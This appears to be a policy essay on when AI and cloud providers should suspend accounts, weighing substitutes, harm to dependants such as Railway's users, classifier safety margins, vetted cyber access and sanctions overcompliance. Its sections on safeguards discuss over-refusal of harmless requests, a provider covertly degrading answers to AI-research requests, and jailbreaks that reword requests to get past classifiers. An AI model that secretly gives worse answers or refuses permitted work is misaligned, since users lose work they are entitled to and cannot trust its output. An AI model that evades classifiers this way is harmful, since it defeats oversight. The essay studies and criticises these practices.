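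A company that loses access to Claude because of its Chinese ownership may be able to buy a rival American model legally. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they were supplying AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網. OpenAI said that it forbade direct access from China but allowed some companies with Chinese backing to use its services from approved countries.

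### A close substitute and a distant one

Suppose a gang uses an AI model to write scam emails that do €100,000 of damage a month. If the provider cuts it off, the gang can download an open-weight model that writes almost as well and still do 95% of the damage, so the cut-off prevents €5,000 of damage a month. A second gang uses the same provider's model to break into company networks, also doing €100,000 of damage a month. No other model it can get is good enough, and by hand it could do only 20% of the damage, so cutting it off prevents €80,000 a month.

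Suppose each gang works through a small software firm's account, and the provider can't tell which of the firm's users is responsible. Suspending the account costs the firm's innocent users €20,000 a month. That loss is reasonable in the second gang's case but not in the first's, although both gangs do the same damage and the provider is equally sure of the evidence.

As with the blocked fake bank, the balance in the first case changes over time. If the email gang needs three days to install its new model, the suspension prevents about €10,000 of damage during that time and costs the innocent users €2,000. Each further month of suspension prevents only €5,000 of damage and costs those users €20,000. The second case may also change, because a better model might become available to the gang next year.

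A cut-off can even increase the harm. A commercial model refuses some requests, and its provider can watch for abuse. If the email gang switches to a model that refuses nothing and does €110,000 of damage instead of €100,000, the cut-off has added €10,000 to the harm.

These percentages are hard to know in advance, but a provider can estimate them. It can test how well rival and open-weight models do the flagged task, and check how many of the accounts it banned last year came back under other names. Angry users' announcements that they are leaving are poor evidence. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that talk of moving to Voat and activity on Voat could diverge.

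### "Someone else will sell it to them"

A provider can still refuse to serve a criminal who has another supplier. A company may decline to take part in a fraud even if the fraud will go ahead without it, and that is reason enough when the cut-off hurts nobody else. But avoiding involvement is a different aim from protecting victims, and it is a weak justification for disconnecting a few hundred innocent people.

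The objection has more force when several providers face the same choice. If two companies offer equally good models, a cut-off by only one of them prevents no harm, but a cut-off by both could prevent nearly all of it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Parler and suggest acting against several fringe platforms at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already cooperate against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A provider can reasonably count the joint effect if it belongs to a working arrangement like this, but not if it merely hopes its rivals will follow.

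Joint action also removes the alternatives that innocent customers rely on. A developer banned by mistake at one company can move to another and lose perhaps a few days' work. If all the companies act on the same mistaken flag, the developer has no other provider to use, so a shared ban needs much better evidence than a ban by one company.

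## Finding out who else depends on the account

In the example of the two gangs, the provider knew that a suspension would cost the software firm's innocent users €20,000 a month. A real provider has to work that out, and its billing records list only the customer who pays.

### How one account comes to support thousands of people

Shared payment is probably the easiest link to overlook. A business can split its work on Google Cloud into separate projects, such as a website and a payroll system, and pay for them all through one billing account. If Google suspends that account over a missed payment or suspected fraud, everything attached to it stops, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. The customer may then have to restart services by hand.

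Suspending one person's account can have the same effect. When Google suspends a cloud project's only owner, it suspends the project too. A second active owner would keep it running. Google sometimes disables a person's access to all its products, as it did to the San Francisco father who photographed his son for a nurse. If he had been the only owner of a small employer's cloud project, the employer could have lost its servers too.

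Resellers buy a service in bulk and sell it to their own customers. In the console that the backup company Veeam supplies to such firms, disabling a reseller also disables every company it manages and immediately ends any backup or restore in progress, according to Veeam's *Disabling and Enabling Resellers*. Google gives its resellers the gentler option of suspending a single customer's billing subaccount, which prevents that customer from creating new virtual machines but leaves existing ones usable.

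Companies often buy access to AI models by the seat, with a login for each employee. An AI product may also send all its users' requests through one API key. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. According to its *User tracking*, if a developer doesn't label its users, all their requests share one identity, so a block that one user triggers can affect the developer's whole account.

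### The Railway outage

Railway runs software for developers who don't want to manage servers. It has more than three million users and hosts about 10 million services, APIs and databases, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). Railway says it spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud, The Stack reports in *Google Cloud goes rogue again, cuts off $2m/month customer without warning* (2026).

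On 19 May 2026 an automated action by Google wrongly suspended Railway's main account and many other customers' accounts. The fullest description, *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), puts the suspension at 22:20 UTC, although Railway's own monitoring had raised the alarm ten minutes earlier. Google reopened the account at 22:29, but the outage lasted about eight hours.

| Time (UTC) | What Railway had back |
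|---|---|
| 22:29 | Access to the account |
| 23:54 | All disks |
| 01:30 | The first computing machines |
| 01:38 | The network |
| 04:00 | The API, dashboard and login system |
| 06:14 | Enough to move from repair to monitoring |

Reopening the account didn't restart the machines or reconnect the disks that the suspension had cut off. The disks, machines and network each had to be recovered separately. Railway then held back its customers' software updates so that the backlog wouldn't overwhelm the system. GitHub, the code-hosting site that many developers use to log in to Railway, started limiting the many repeated requests, which blocked some logins and updates for a while. When Khanduri and De Arkland wrote the report, they were still waiting to hear whether the network's slow return was Google's fault.

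Railway also ran customers' programs on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware, and the suspension did not stop those machines. But visitors reach the programs through Railway's edge proxies, servers that look up each program's location in a routing table, and the software that supplied this table ran on Google Cloud. The proxies had a temporary copy, which began to expire at 22:35. After that, they returned "not found" errors for programs still running normally. At the worst point, nobody could reach anything hosted on Railway in any region.

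Customers also couldn't reach their database backups because the dashboard and API were both down, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*. One business customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. The figure of three million covers Railway's own users, and nobody seems to have counted the people who use what those developers built.

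Railway took responsibility for depending on a single supplier. When it moved to its own hardware in 2025, it left its API and database with Google because it considered the risk acceptable, The Stack reports. It now plans to keep Google Cloud only as a backup for the systems that carry customers' traffic.

Google had made no public statement about the cause when InfoQ covered the outage. TechRadar, without naming a source, reported that Google had seen a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had already warned the affected users. Railway's engineers write that Google contacted no individual customers beforehand. Perhaps the warnings went to other accounts, or Railway missed them. Neither InfoQ nor TechRadar reports any evidence of mining on Railway. Even if there was some, illicit mining mostly uses up computing time that nobody pays for or leaves a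 hacked customer with the bill, which is a weak reason to stop 10 million services without calling Railway first.

### When a whole organisation loses its AI model

The suspension at Belo shows how little an affected organisation may learn about why it was suspended. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's email cited a breach of its usage policy without saying which rule was broken or by whom, and that the only way to respond was an online form. Nothing published shows that any one employee set off the flag.

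In a similar complaint from the same month, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a user posting as alpinisme made the unconfirmed claim that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company had lost their Claude accounts together. Each received an email that read like a personal ban, so alpinisme first looked for a cause in their own recent activity. The keys for the company's separate API account still worked and the company received a renewal bill, but the banned administrators couldn't open the account to check usage. If this is accurate, the ban stopped 70 people's work but would still have let an abuser with an API key continue.

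According to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a member in good standing can now ask for a review when Anthropic has put their organisation on hold. Anthropic's warnings to API customers still depend on violations across the whole account. If the threshold is a number of violations rather than a share of requests, it penalises large products, just as counting complaints penalises large hosting companies.

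OpenAI's customers can reduce the risk that one user's activity cuts off everyone else by attaching a "safety identifier", a code for the individual end user, to each request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if activity looks suspicious, OpenAI may then cut off only that user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access. Developers can also send identifiers through an intermediary such as Vercel, whose *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how its gateway forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

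The narrower block can be harsher on the person blocked. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers dangerous biology and chemistry, warns that the company currently can't unblock an individual identifier. A customer could give a wrongly blocked user a new identifier, but a careless customer could also give one to an abuser.

### Five questions about an account

Providers should find out who depends on an account when the customer signs up or grows, because there may be no time to do so after an alarm goes off. They need answers to five questions.

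1. What does the account run? Steady public traffic day and night suggests a live service, and a single test machine does not. Only the customer can explain hidden links like Railway's routing table.
2. Who are its users? They may be the customer's own staff, members of the public, or businesses with customers of their own. A rough number is enough.
3. Is any service essential? The customer should identify anything whose failure could endanger people or stop them being able to pay for food or receive wages.
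4. How long would recovery take? The answer should cover the time until the last service works again, and whether the customer has backups elsewhere.
5. Can the customer remove an offender itself? It needs records that trace activity to a user, the power to block that user, and someone who answers the phone at night.

Whether a customer recovers at all can depend on its backups. In 2024 Google deleted an Australian fund's cloud data by mistake, not as part of a suspension, and the fund recovered thanks to a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). *WORD OF CAUTION*, a post on Google's developer forum, says Google froze a small organisation's entire cloud account, including its backups. The user who posted it admits breaching Google's terms through its Gemini model API.

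Some providers already expect customers to deal with violations by their own users. Under the Google Maps Platform terms quoted by ConductAtlas, Google notifies the customer of an end user's violation and allows 24 hours to correct it. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises API customers to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules.

The answers are useless if the system that suspends accounts can't read them. A provider could mark accounts with many dependants so that a person reviews any automated flag before the account is suspended. Railway's spending alone should have been enough to trigger such a review. But spending is a poor guide to how many others depend on a small account. SSLMate kept its Google Cloud account almost entirely to connect with its customers' own accounts, for tasks such as validating their website certificates. Its owner complains in *Google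 Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025) that Google gave no notice of any of the suspensions.

Customers will also be tempted to exaggerate how many people rely on them. The provider can check their answers against the account's traffic and make a false answer a breach of contract.

### Three abusers among 2,000 customers

Suppose a platform rents its servers from a cloud company and has 2,000 customers, three of whom run fake bank sites. If the cloud company suspends the platform for eight hours, the other 1,997 customers lose a total of 15,976 customer-hours of service. If it instead gives the platform two hours to remove the three, innocent customers lose no service, but the fraud may continue for those two hours.

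If an hour offline costs an innocent customer €5 on average, the suspension costs €79,880. The company should suspend the platform at once only if the fraud would do more damage than that in the two hours the platform takes to act, or about €40,000 an hour. Three clumsy fake sites that steal €300 an hour between them would take €600 in that time, so the company should wait. If the sites are emptying business bank accounts at €100,000 an hour, waiting costs €200,000, so the company should suspend immediately.

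The platform may fail to act, in which case the company has to suspend it after two hours anyway. If *q* is the chance that the platform removes the three in time, waiting is better when

2 × hourly damage from the abuse < *q* × cost of the suspension.

An 80% chance lowers the break-even point from about €40,000 an hour to €32,000, and a 10% chance lowers it to about €4,000. A platform that has ignored earlier warnings therefore deserves much less patience than one that has always responded within the hour.

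The cloud company should measure the length of a suspension as the time customers are offline. Railway reports that its account was closed for nine minutes, a period about which Google says nothing. If the cloud company counted only those nine minutes, it would estimate the loss at about 300 customer-hours instead of 15,976.

An average can also hide the customer who would be harmed most. If one of the 1,997 runs an ambulance dispatch system, and each hour without it does €50,000 of harm, the suspension costs another €400,000. The fraud would then have to do about €240,000 of damage an hour to justify the suspension.

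Waiting makes little sense if the platform's owners are part of the fraud, since a warning would give them time to hide the evidence. An hourly rate also doesn't fit every kind of abuse. An intruder copying a hospital's patient records may finish in 20 minutes, and nobody can retrieve the copies.

### Whether large customers become immune

If harm to innocent dependants counts as a reason not to suspend an account, a big platform can expect gentler treatment than a small one. Its owners may then spend less on policing their users, and abusers may move there for protection. This worry is reasonable, since Cox, the internet provider that Sony sued, had obvious commercial reasons to keep the universities and regional providers whose accounts kept attracting copyright notices.

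When other people depend on a platform's account, the provider has a reason to give the platform time before cutting it off, but not to exempt it permanently. OpenAI warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold. If they continue, usually for seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model. It can block individual users before then, but the whole organisation can still lose access if violations are repeated. Seven days would be far too long if the warning were the only safeguard, but OpenAI also returns errors during that time, which makes the delay easier to defend.

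A provider can shorten the deadline after each failure and require a platform to label its users before accepting more. Some platforms will support services so important that nobody believes a threat to suspend the platform overnight. The provider can still end the contract with several months' notice, so that the hospitals and shops can move before the servers stop. Moving takes work and money, but it harms them far less than an outage without warning.

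Small customers could still complain of favouritism if only large ones got two hours to respond. It is fairer to give that time to any customer that serves other people and can remove an offender. A hosting firm with 20 clients would qualify, while a company with 20,000 servers and no outside users might not.

### How much a provider may know about downstream users

A provider could map dependence most thoroughly by looking inside every account, but that would defeat much of the purpose of protecting the people there. Google's account managers can't see the data in customers' projects, and Google Cloud won't accept their word as proof of who owns a project. It also doesn't give resellers access to their customers' projects when the resellers ask for help recovering them.

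Customers can use codes to tell a provider which user made a request without sending names. Anthropic makes these codes optional and asks for hashes instead of real identities. A hash protects users less than it seems to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches. A random code is safer, and Vercel accepts either. But a code has to stay the same for the provider to isolate an abuser, which also lets the provider link any one person's requests over months.

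A provider also can't tell from codes what users would lose. For that, it mostly needs numbers and categories, such as "about 2,000 businesses, including one ambulance service". A platform for whistleblowers may refuse, with good reason, to disclose even that much. The provider can still ask it for an estimated recovery time and a phone number for someone who can remove an abuser at any hour.

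## Choosing the narrowest measure that works

Once a provider knows roughly who depends on an account, it can apply the necessity step of the proportionality test, which means looking for the least harmful measure that works.

### From a warning to termination

The measures below run roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Measure | What it stops | Who else it affects | How people evade it | Time to undo |
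|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Careless misuse | Almost nobody | By ignoring it | None needed |
| Slower service | Abuse that needs volume | Everyone on the account | By using more accounts | Minutes |
| Fallback model | The stronger model's extra help | People with similar but harmless requests, who get a weaker answer | By rewording or splitting the request | Seconds for one request, weeks to retrain a classifier |
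| Blocking a request | Any answer to that request | The same people, who get no answer | In the same way | The same |
| Removing a feature | Abuse that relies on the feature | Every honest user of the feature | By finding another technique | Minutes, unless customers have rebuilt their software |
| Stopping a workload | One computing job | People waiting for its results | By disguising or splitting the job | Minutes to hours, if the job saved its progress |
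| Suspension with access to data | Everything except downloading files | Everyone who depends on the account | By opening a new account | Minutes for the account, often hours for its services |
| Termination | All use, and possibly access to stored data | The same people, permanently | By opening a new account | Days or weeks, and never for deleted data |

Which measure is narrowest can depend on the account. Slowing down a platform with 2,000 customers inconveniences all of them, while blocking one request affects one person. Slowing service also fails against abusers who spread their work thinly over many accounts, as the distillers linked to Alibaba did.

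Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a feature the company is withdrawing to make distillation harder. The feature let developers edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning, and distillers used it to extract that reasoning. Anthropic withdrew it from new API accounts first and will extend the change to everyone with future models. The delay gives honest customers time to adapt their software, but it also lets distillers who already have accounts keep using the technique.

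A customer may disguise a workload so that the provider doesn't stop it. Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion as an unsolved research problem.

Letting customers download their data during a suspension protects innocent ones, who can then restart elsewhere. Allowing downloads is a mistake when the files themselves are the problem, as with stolen patient records. The provider can instead freeze those files and neither delete nor release them until someone has reviewed the case.

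### The classifier's safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous a request looks, and the AI company chooses the score at which it blocks the request or passes it to a fallback model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes some cybersecurity requests as clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and others as ambiguous, such as finding flaws. Anthropic's classifiers block both kinds. They also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin.

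The margin catches harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which trick a model or its classifiers into allowing something forbidden. A weak jailbreak may get a user only answers that fall within the margin, and those do little damage.

Suppose a model receives a million security requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 900 of the harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 990 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones, which is 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. If a refusal costs an honest user €1 in lost time, the wide margin is justified only if the additional harmful requests would each do at least €1,000 of damage. If a fallback model answers instead and the loss is only 20 cents, that threshold falls to €200.

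In 2025 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was targeting only "the most pernicious" biological misuse. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and it feared well-resourced attackers. So it passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

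### Small losses for many people

A narrow measure still causes collateral harm, but spreads it over more people. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If a service has a million sessions a day and 4% of them lose three minutes each, its users lose 2,000 hours a day, or 250 eight-hour workdays. Hardly anyone appeals over three minutes, so this harm doesn't show up in figures on bans and appeals.

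The harm also falls unevenly, which the average doesn't show. A novelist might never have a request blocked, while a virologist could get almost no help from Fable 5 at work.

Anthropic's defence in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) is that it would otherwise have had to delay the model's release for weeks or months. This is a good defence of the launch, because biologists still had Opus 4.8 and everyone else got the better model sooner, but it weakens as narrower classifiers become possible. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly got through, but professional virology and drug development did not.

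With Fable 5.1, Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of that reduction came from letting the model look for software flaws, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy alone. Progress has also been uneven, since the classifier that Anthropic added to end US export controls on Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests. A provider that starts with a wide safety margin should set a date to review it, because the margin may otherwise stay in place after it is no longer needed.

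### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic promised in its launch post to tell users whenever Fable 5 passed a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety document, described another restriction that users would not see. Fable 5 would give worse answers to requests for help developing leading language models, for instance with the systems used to train them.

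The system card passage quoted by Willison (2026) lists the methods for applying the limits: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, or slightly adjusting the model itself. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms already banned the use of Claude to build competing models, and it did not want to speed up developers who were willing to break those terms.

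Researchers objected within hours of the release on 9 June. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as saying it was appalling to lose access by "under the table" means. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

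Anthropic apologised the next day. It said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would get a reason for each refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It kept the restriction, citing its terms and national security.

Anthropic had a serious reason for secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, which explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, and that hidden ones could be narrower and produce very few false positives. Automated jailbreaks try one wording after another and keep whatever gets past the classifier, and a slightly worse answer gives them much less information than a visible block would.

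But the 0.03% figure understates the harm. If a model weakens three answers in 10,000 and users can't tell which, they have reason to doubt all 10,000. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, several AI safety researchers could not work out whether their projects would trigger the limits and hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about, so the provider loses a way to correct its classifier.

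A reader commented under the essay that, after the change, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader thought the work was good and would have missed the switch without the notice.

Anthropic warned that openness might mean more false positives for users. Even so, someone who knows about a restriction can rephrase the question, complain or use another model. Providers should therefore tell users when they have restricted an answer, though they need not reveal exactly what triggered it. They can deal with probing by watching for accounts that set off many blocks in a row. Secrecy is easier to justify when it affects only one account that a reviewer has already tied to an attack, and nobody else relies on the answers.

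### Fuller access for vetted researchers

Antipov (2026) reported in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* that ChatGPT and Claude could refuse to analyse a flaw even for researchers who had the product owner's permission. The wording of a request can't prove permission, so OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to vet the people who ask.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a working exploit. With the access given to vetted defenders, it wrote one but declined to use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, prepared the live attack and tested it on a practice server. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable.

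Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists their terms.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
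| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individual applicants must show a photo ID, and organisations must also give their registration details. Most members must let Anthropic keep their data to check for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as accepting closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. From 15 December 2026, even the Defense tier requires logins that resist phishing and forbids long-lived API keys. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

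These terms leave out some legitimate researchers. People on the free plan can't join, and independent researchers can't get the Red Team tier, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Security companies also can't yet use the programme for products that let their own customers prompt the model.

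Biologists have had fewer options. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements and apply through their account representative. Anthropic developed its biology programme with the US government, and at first gave Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, only to a set of US organisations. A university laboratory in Nairobi could have failed to qualify even with excellent safety procedures.

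Governments can also decide which customers get access. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty about the government's "trusted partner" programme for early access to models.

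Vetting is milder than blocking all security or biology work, and applicants who are refused can still use the ordinary models. But vetting favours people with employers and certificates, so providers need a route for those who can prove their competence in other ways.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited such use, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

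On 25 September, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence for parts of a report alleging mass surveillance, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had examined its own business records, not the customer's data. In a statement quoted in JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*, he said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

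In Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025), human rights groups called on Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. A protest group of Microsoft workers complained that most of the military contract remained intact, according to TechYes' *Microsoft block israeli military cloud ai services palestine protests*.

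Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, drawing on JNS, questioned the source of the allegations by calling +972 and Local Call "far-left". A stronger objection would be that a private supplier should not judge how a country at war gathers intelligence, especially on evidence the public can't see. Microsoft could reply that it was enforcing its own terms and had checked the report before acting.

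Whether the measure was too narrow depends on its aim. If Microsoft wanted to keep mass surveillance off Azure, disabling the services involved was enough, and ending its cybersecurity work would have added harm without advancing that aim. If it wanted to avoid contributing to any serious abuse by the military, it also had to examine the rest of the contract.

It is doubtful that Microsoft's action affected the surveillance itself. According to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), the unit had moved the data within days of the August investigation and reportedly planned to store it with Amazon. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the investigation appeared, so it may have ended its own involvement without ending the surveillance.

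### A decision table with two cases

Suppose two accounts set off the same classifier by asking for exploits. One belongs to an established security firm that protects 60 small businesses. The other was opened yesterday with a stolen payment card, and a reviewer can see it running commands inside a hospital's network.

| Factor | How it affects the choice | Security firm | New account |
|---|---|---|---|
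| Certainty of evidence | Weak evidence supports only measures that are quick to undo | 10% likely to be abuse | 95% likely to be abuse |
| Severity | Minor damage rarely justifies more than blocking the harmful use | Moderate financial loss | Danger to patients |
| Urgency | If the customer can reply before the damage happens, ask first | A day's delay is safe | Damage may occur within minutes |
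| Substitutes | The easier they are to get, the less collateral harm a cut-off can justify | Other models write similar exploits | No close substitute |
| Dependants | The more there are, the stronger the case for acting on one user or request | 60 businesses | None known |

The formula for deciding whether to act on an account can also compare two measures, if it counts only what the harsher one adds. Moving to the harsher measure is worthwhile when

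*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *H* + *D*.

As before, *p* is the probability of abuse, *G* the damage prevented and *H* the harm to an innocent customer. The new term, *D*, is the harm to people who depend on the account, which they suffer whether or not there is abuse.

The provider already answers the security firm's exploit requests with a fallback model. Suspending the firm for a day would prevent a further €20,000 of damage if the firm were an abuser. It would cost the firm €5,000 if it were innocent, and would cost its clients €10,000 either way. At a 10% chance of abuse, the expected gain is €2,000 and the expected cost is €14,500, so the provider should leave the fallback in place, ask what the firm is testing and invite it to apply for verified access. Suspension would make sense only if the provider were more than 60% sure of abuse.

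If the provider only blocked the new account's requests one at a time, the attacker could keep rewording them. Suspending the account would prevent another €500,000 of damage if it belongs to the attacker, and would cost the customer €200 if it belongs to someone innocent. At a 95% chance that it belongs to the attacker, the expected gain is €475,000 and the expected cost is €10, so the provider should suspend the account immediately. It should freeze the files, because deleting them could destroy evidence.

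The reviewer could still be wrong, because an authorised test of the hospital's defences would produce much the same commands. The provider should call the hospital as soon as it suspends the account. If the hospital hired the tester, the provider can restore the account within the hour, with all its files intact.

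## Following sanctions without going further than they require

When a state sanctions a customer, the law may require part of the cut-off, and the provider can face a heavy fine for not complying. But sanctions seldom forbid everything a provider does for a customer. Overcompliance means refusing more people or services than a sanctions law requires, to avoid risk or cost. It fails the necessity step of the proportionality test because a narrower cut-off would also comply with the law.

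### What the law forbids

Most sanctions work through lists. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American list, and on 9 October 2026 it added the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. According to Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October 9, 2026* (2026), which reproduces the entry, the listing freezes any of the court's property that is in the United States or held by Americans, unless a licence or exception applies. American companies also need permission to sell services to a listed customer.

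The European Union has similar lists. Regulation 269/2014, its main law for listing people and companies over Russia's war against Ukraine, freezes their assets and forbids EU companies to make funds or "economic resources" available to them. It defines economic resources as assets other than money that someone could use to obtain money, goods or services. Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, quotes European Commission guidance that "labour and services can be considered as economic resources", so the term might cover even an email account, which doesn't obviously fit the definition. The word "can" leaves each provider to work out whether its own service counts, and a cautious one will assume that it does.

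A company can fall under sanctions without appearing on any list, so a provider that only searches the lists for a customer's name can miss it. OFAC treats a company as blocked if listed persons together own at least half of it, so two listed shareholders with 30% and 25% are enough. A licence for winding down business with two listed ICC judges therefore also covered any entity in which they owned 50% or more, according to regalert.today's *Publication of International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations Web General License 11* (2026). Under EU guidance, control of a company also counts, so a smaller stake may be enough.

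Other sanctions apply to a whole country or industry. Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, says in its draft paper *Sanctions and digital rights* (2023) that the American embargo on Cuba is more than 60 years old and now affects even email services. Since late 2023 the EU has banned the supply of business-management software to companies established in Russia, whether or not they are on a sanctions list. Secondary sanctions also reach foreign companies, and Bank Melli blamed them for the loss of its Telekom contracts in November 2018. Christakis recounts that SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries messages between banks, suspended some Iranian banks that month, and that the EU publicly regretted the decision.

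Governments also permit some transactions that sanctions would otherwise forbid. A general licence is a standing permission for a class of such transactions, and a specific licence lets one applicant carry out a particular transaction. OFAC's *Selected General Licenses Issued* includes a general licence for telecommunications and some internet communications involving Ansarallah, the Houthi movement in Yemen. These permissions change often. A similar licence for Russia, number 25D, now appears in OFAC's *Archive of Selected Revoked and Expired General Licenses*, so a provider using an old compliance manual may rely on a permission that is no longer in force.

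The statute behind most American sanctions also exempts personal communications that involve no transfer of anything of value, which helps free messaging more than paid hosting. Access Now calls the distinction between free and paid services arbitrary and points out that it gives card companies and payment processors a large say in who gets access.

### Why refusing the customer pays

A provider that thinks only of its own accounts will keep a customer if

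margin > chance of a violation × penalty + cost of checking.

Suppose a provider earns a margin of $240 a year from a customer. Serving the customer carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $300,000 penalty, which is an expected cost of $30, and a lawyer charges $400 to review the case. The total of $430 exceeds the margin, so the provider refuses the customer. This saves the provider $190 but costs the customer $5,000, about 26 times as much.

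These figures are illustrative, but the penalty is realistic. For most sanctions programmes, the maximum civil penalty is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Baker McKenzie's *Annual Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for OFAC, State, Commerce and DOE*. The 2025 figure still applies because a government shutdown left the United States without the inflation data for a 2026 increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. Breaches of the Cuba embargo fall under an older statute, and OFAC gives their maximum penalty as $111,308. Wilful offenders risk a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile.

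OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that didn't know it was breaking the law, while the EU regulation excludes liability for people who did not know and had no reasonable cause to suspect that they were breaching it. But a 2024 directive requires member states to provide for fines on companies of at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million for the most serious intentional breaches.

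In the example, the penalty matters much less than the cost of checking.

| Change to the example | Expected penalty | Cost of checking | Total | Decision at a margin of $240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $400 | $430 | Refuse |
| Current US maximum of $377,700 | $38 | $400 | $438 | Refuse |
| Penalty cut by half | $15 | $400 | $415 | Refuse |
| Clear licence shortens the review | $30 | $50 | $80 | Keep |
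| One $20,000 review covers 1,000 customers | $30 | $20 | $50 | Keep |

Judging the risk by the maximum penalty also exaggerates it. If a company reports its own violation and the case isn't egregious, the starting penalty under OFAC's guidelines is half the transaction's value, or $500 for a $1,000 subscription. But a provider that never checked anything can't count on this treatment, and OFAC may treat each payment as a separate violation. Even an investigation that ends without a fine costs the company lawyers' fees.

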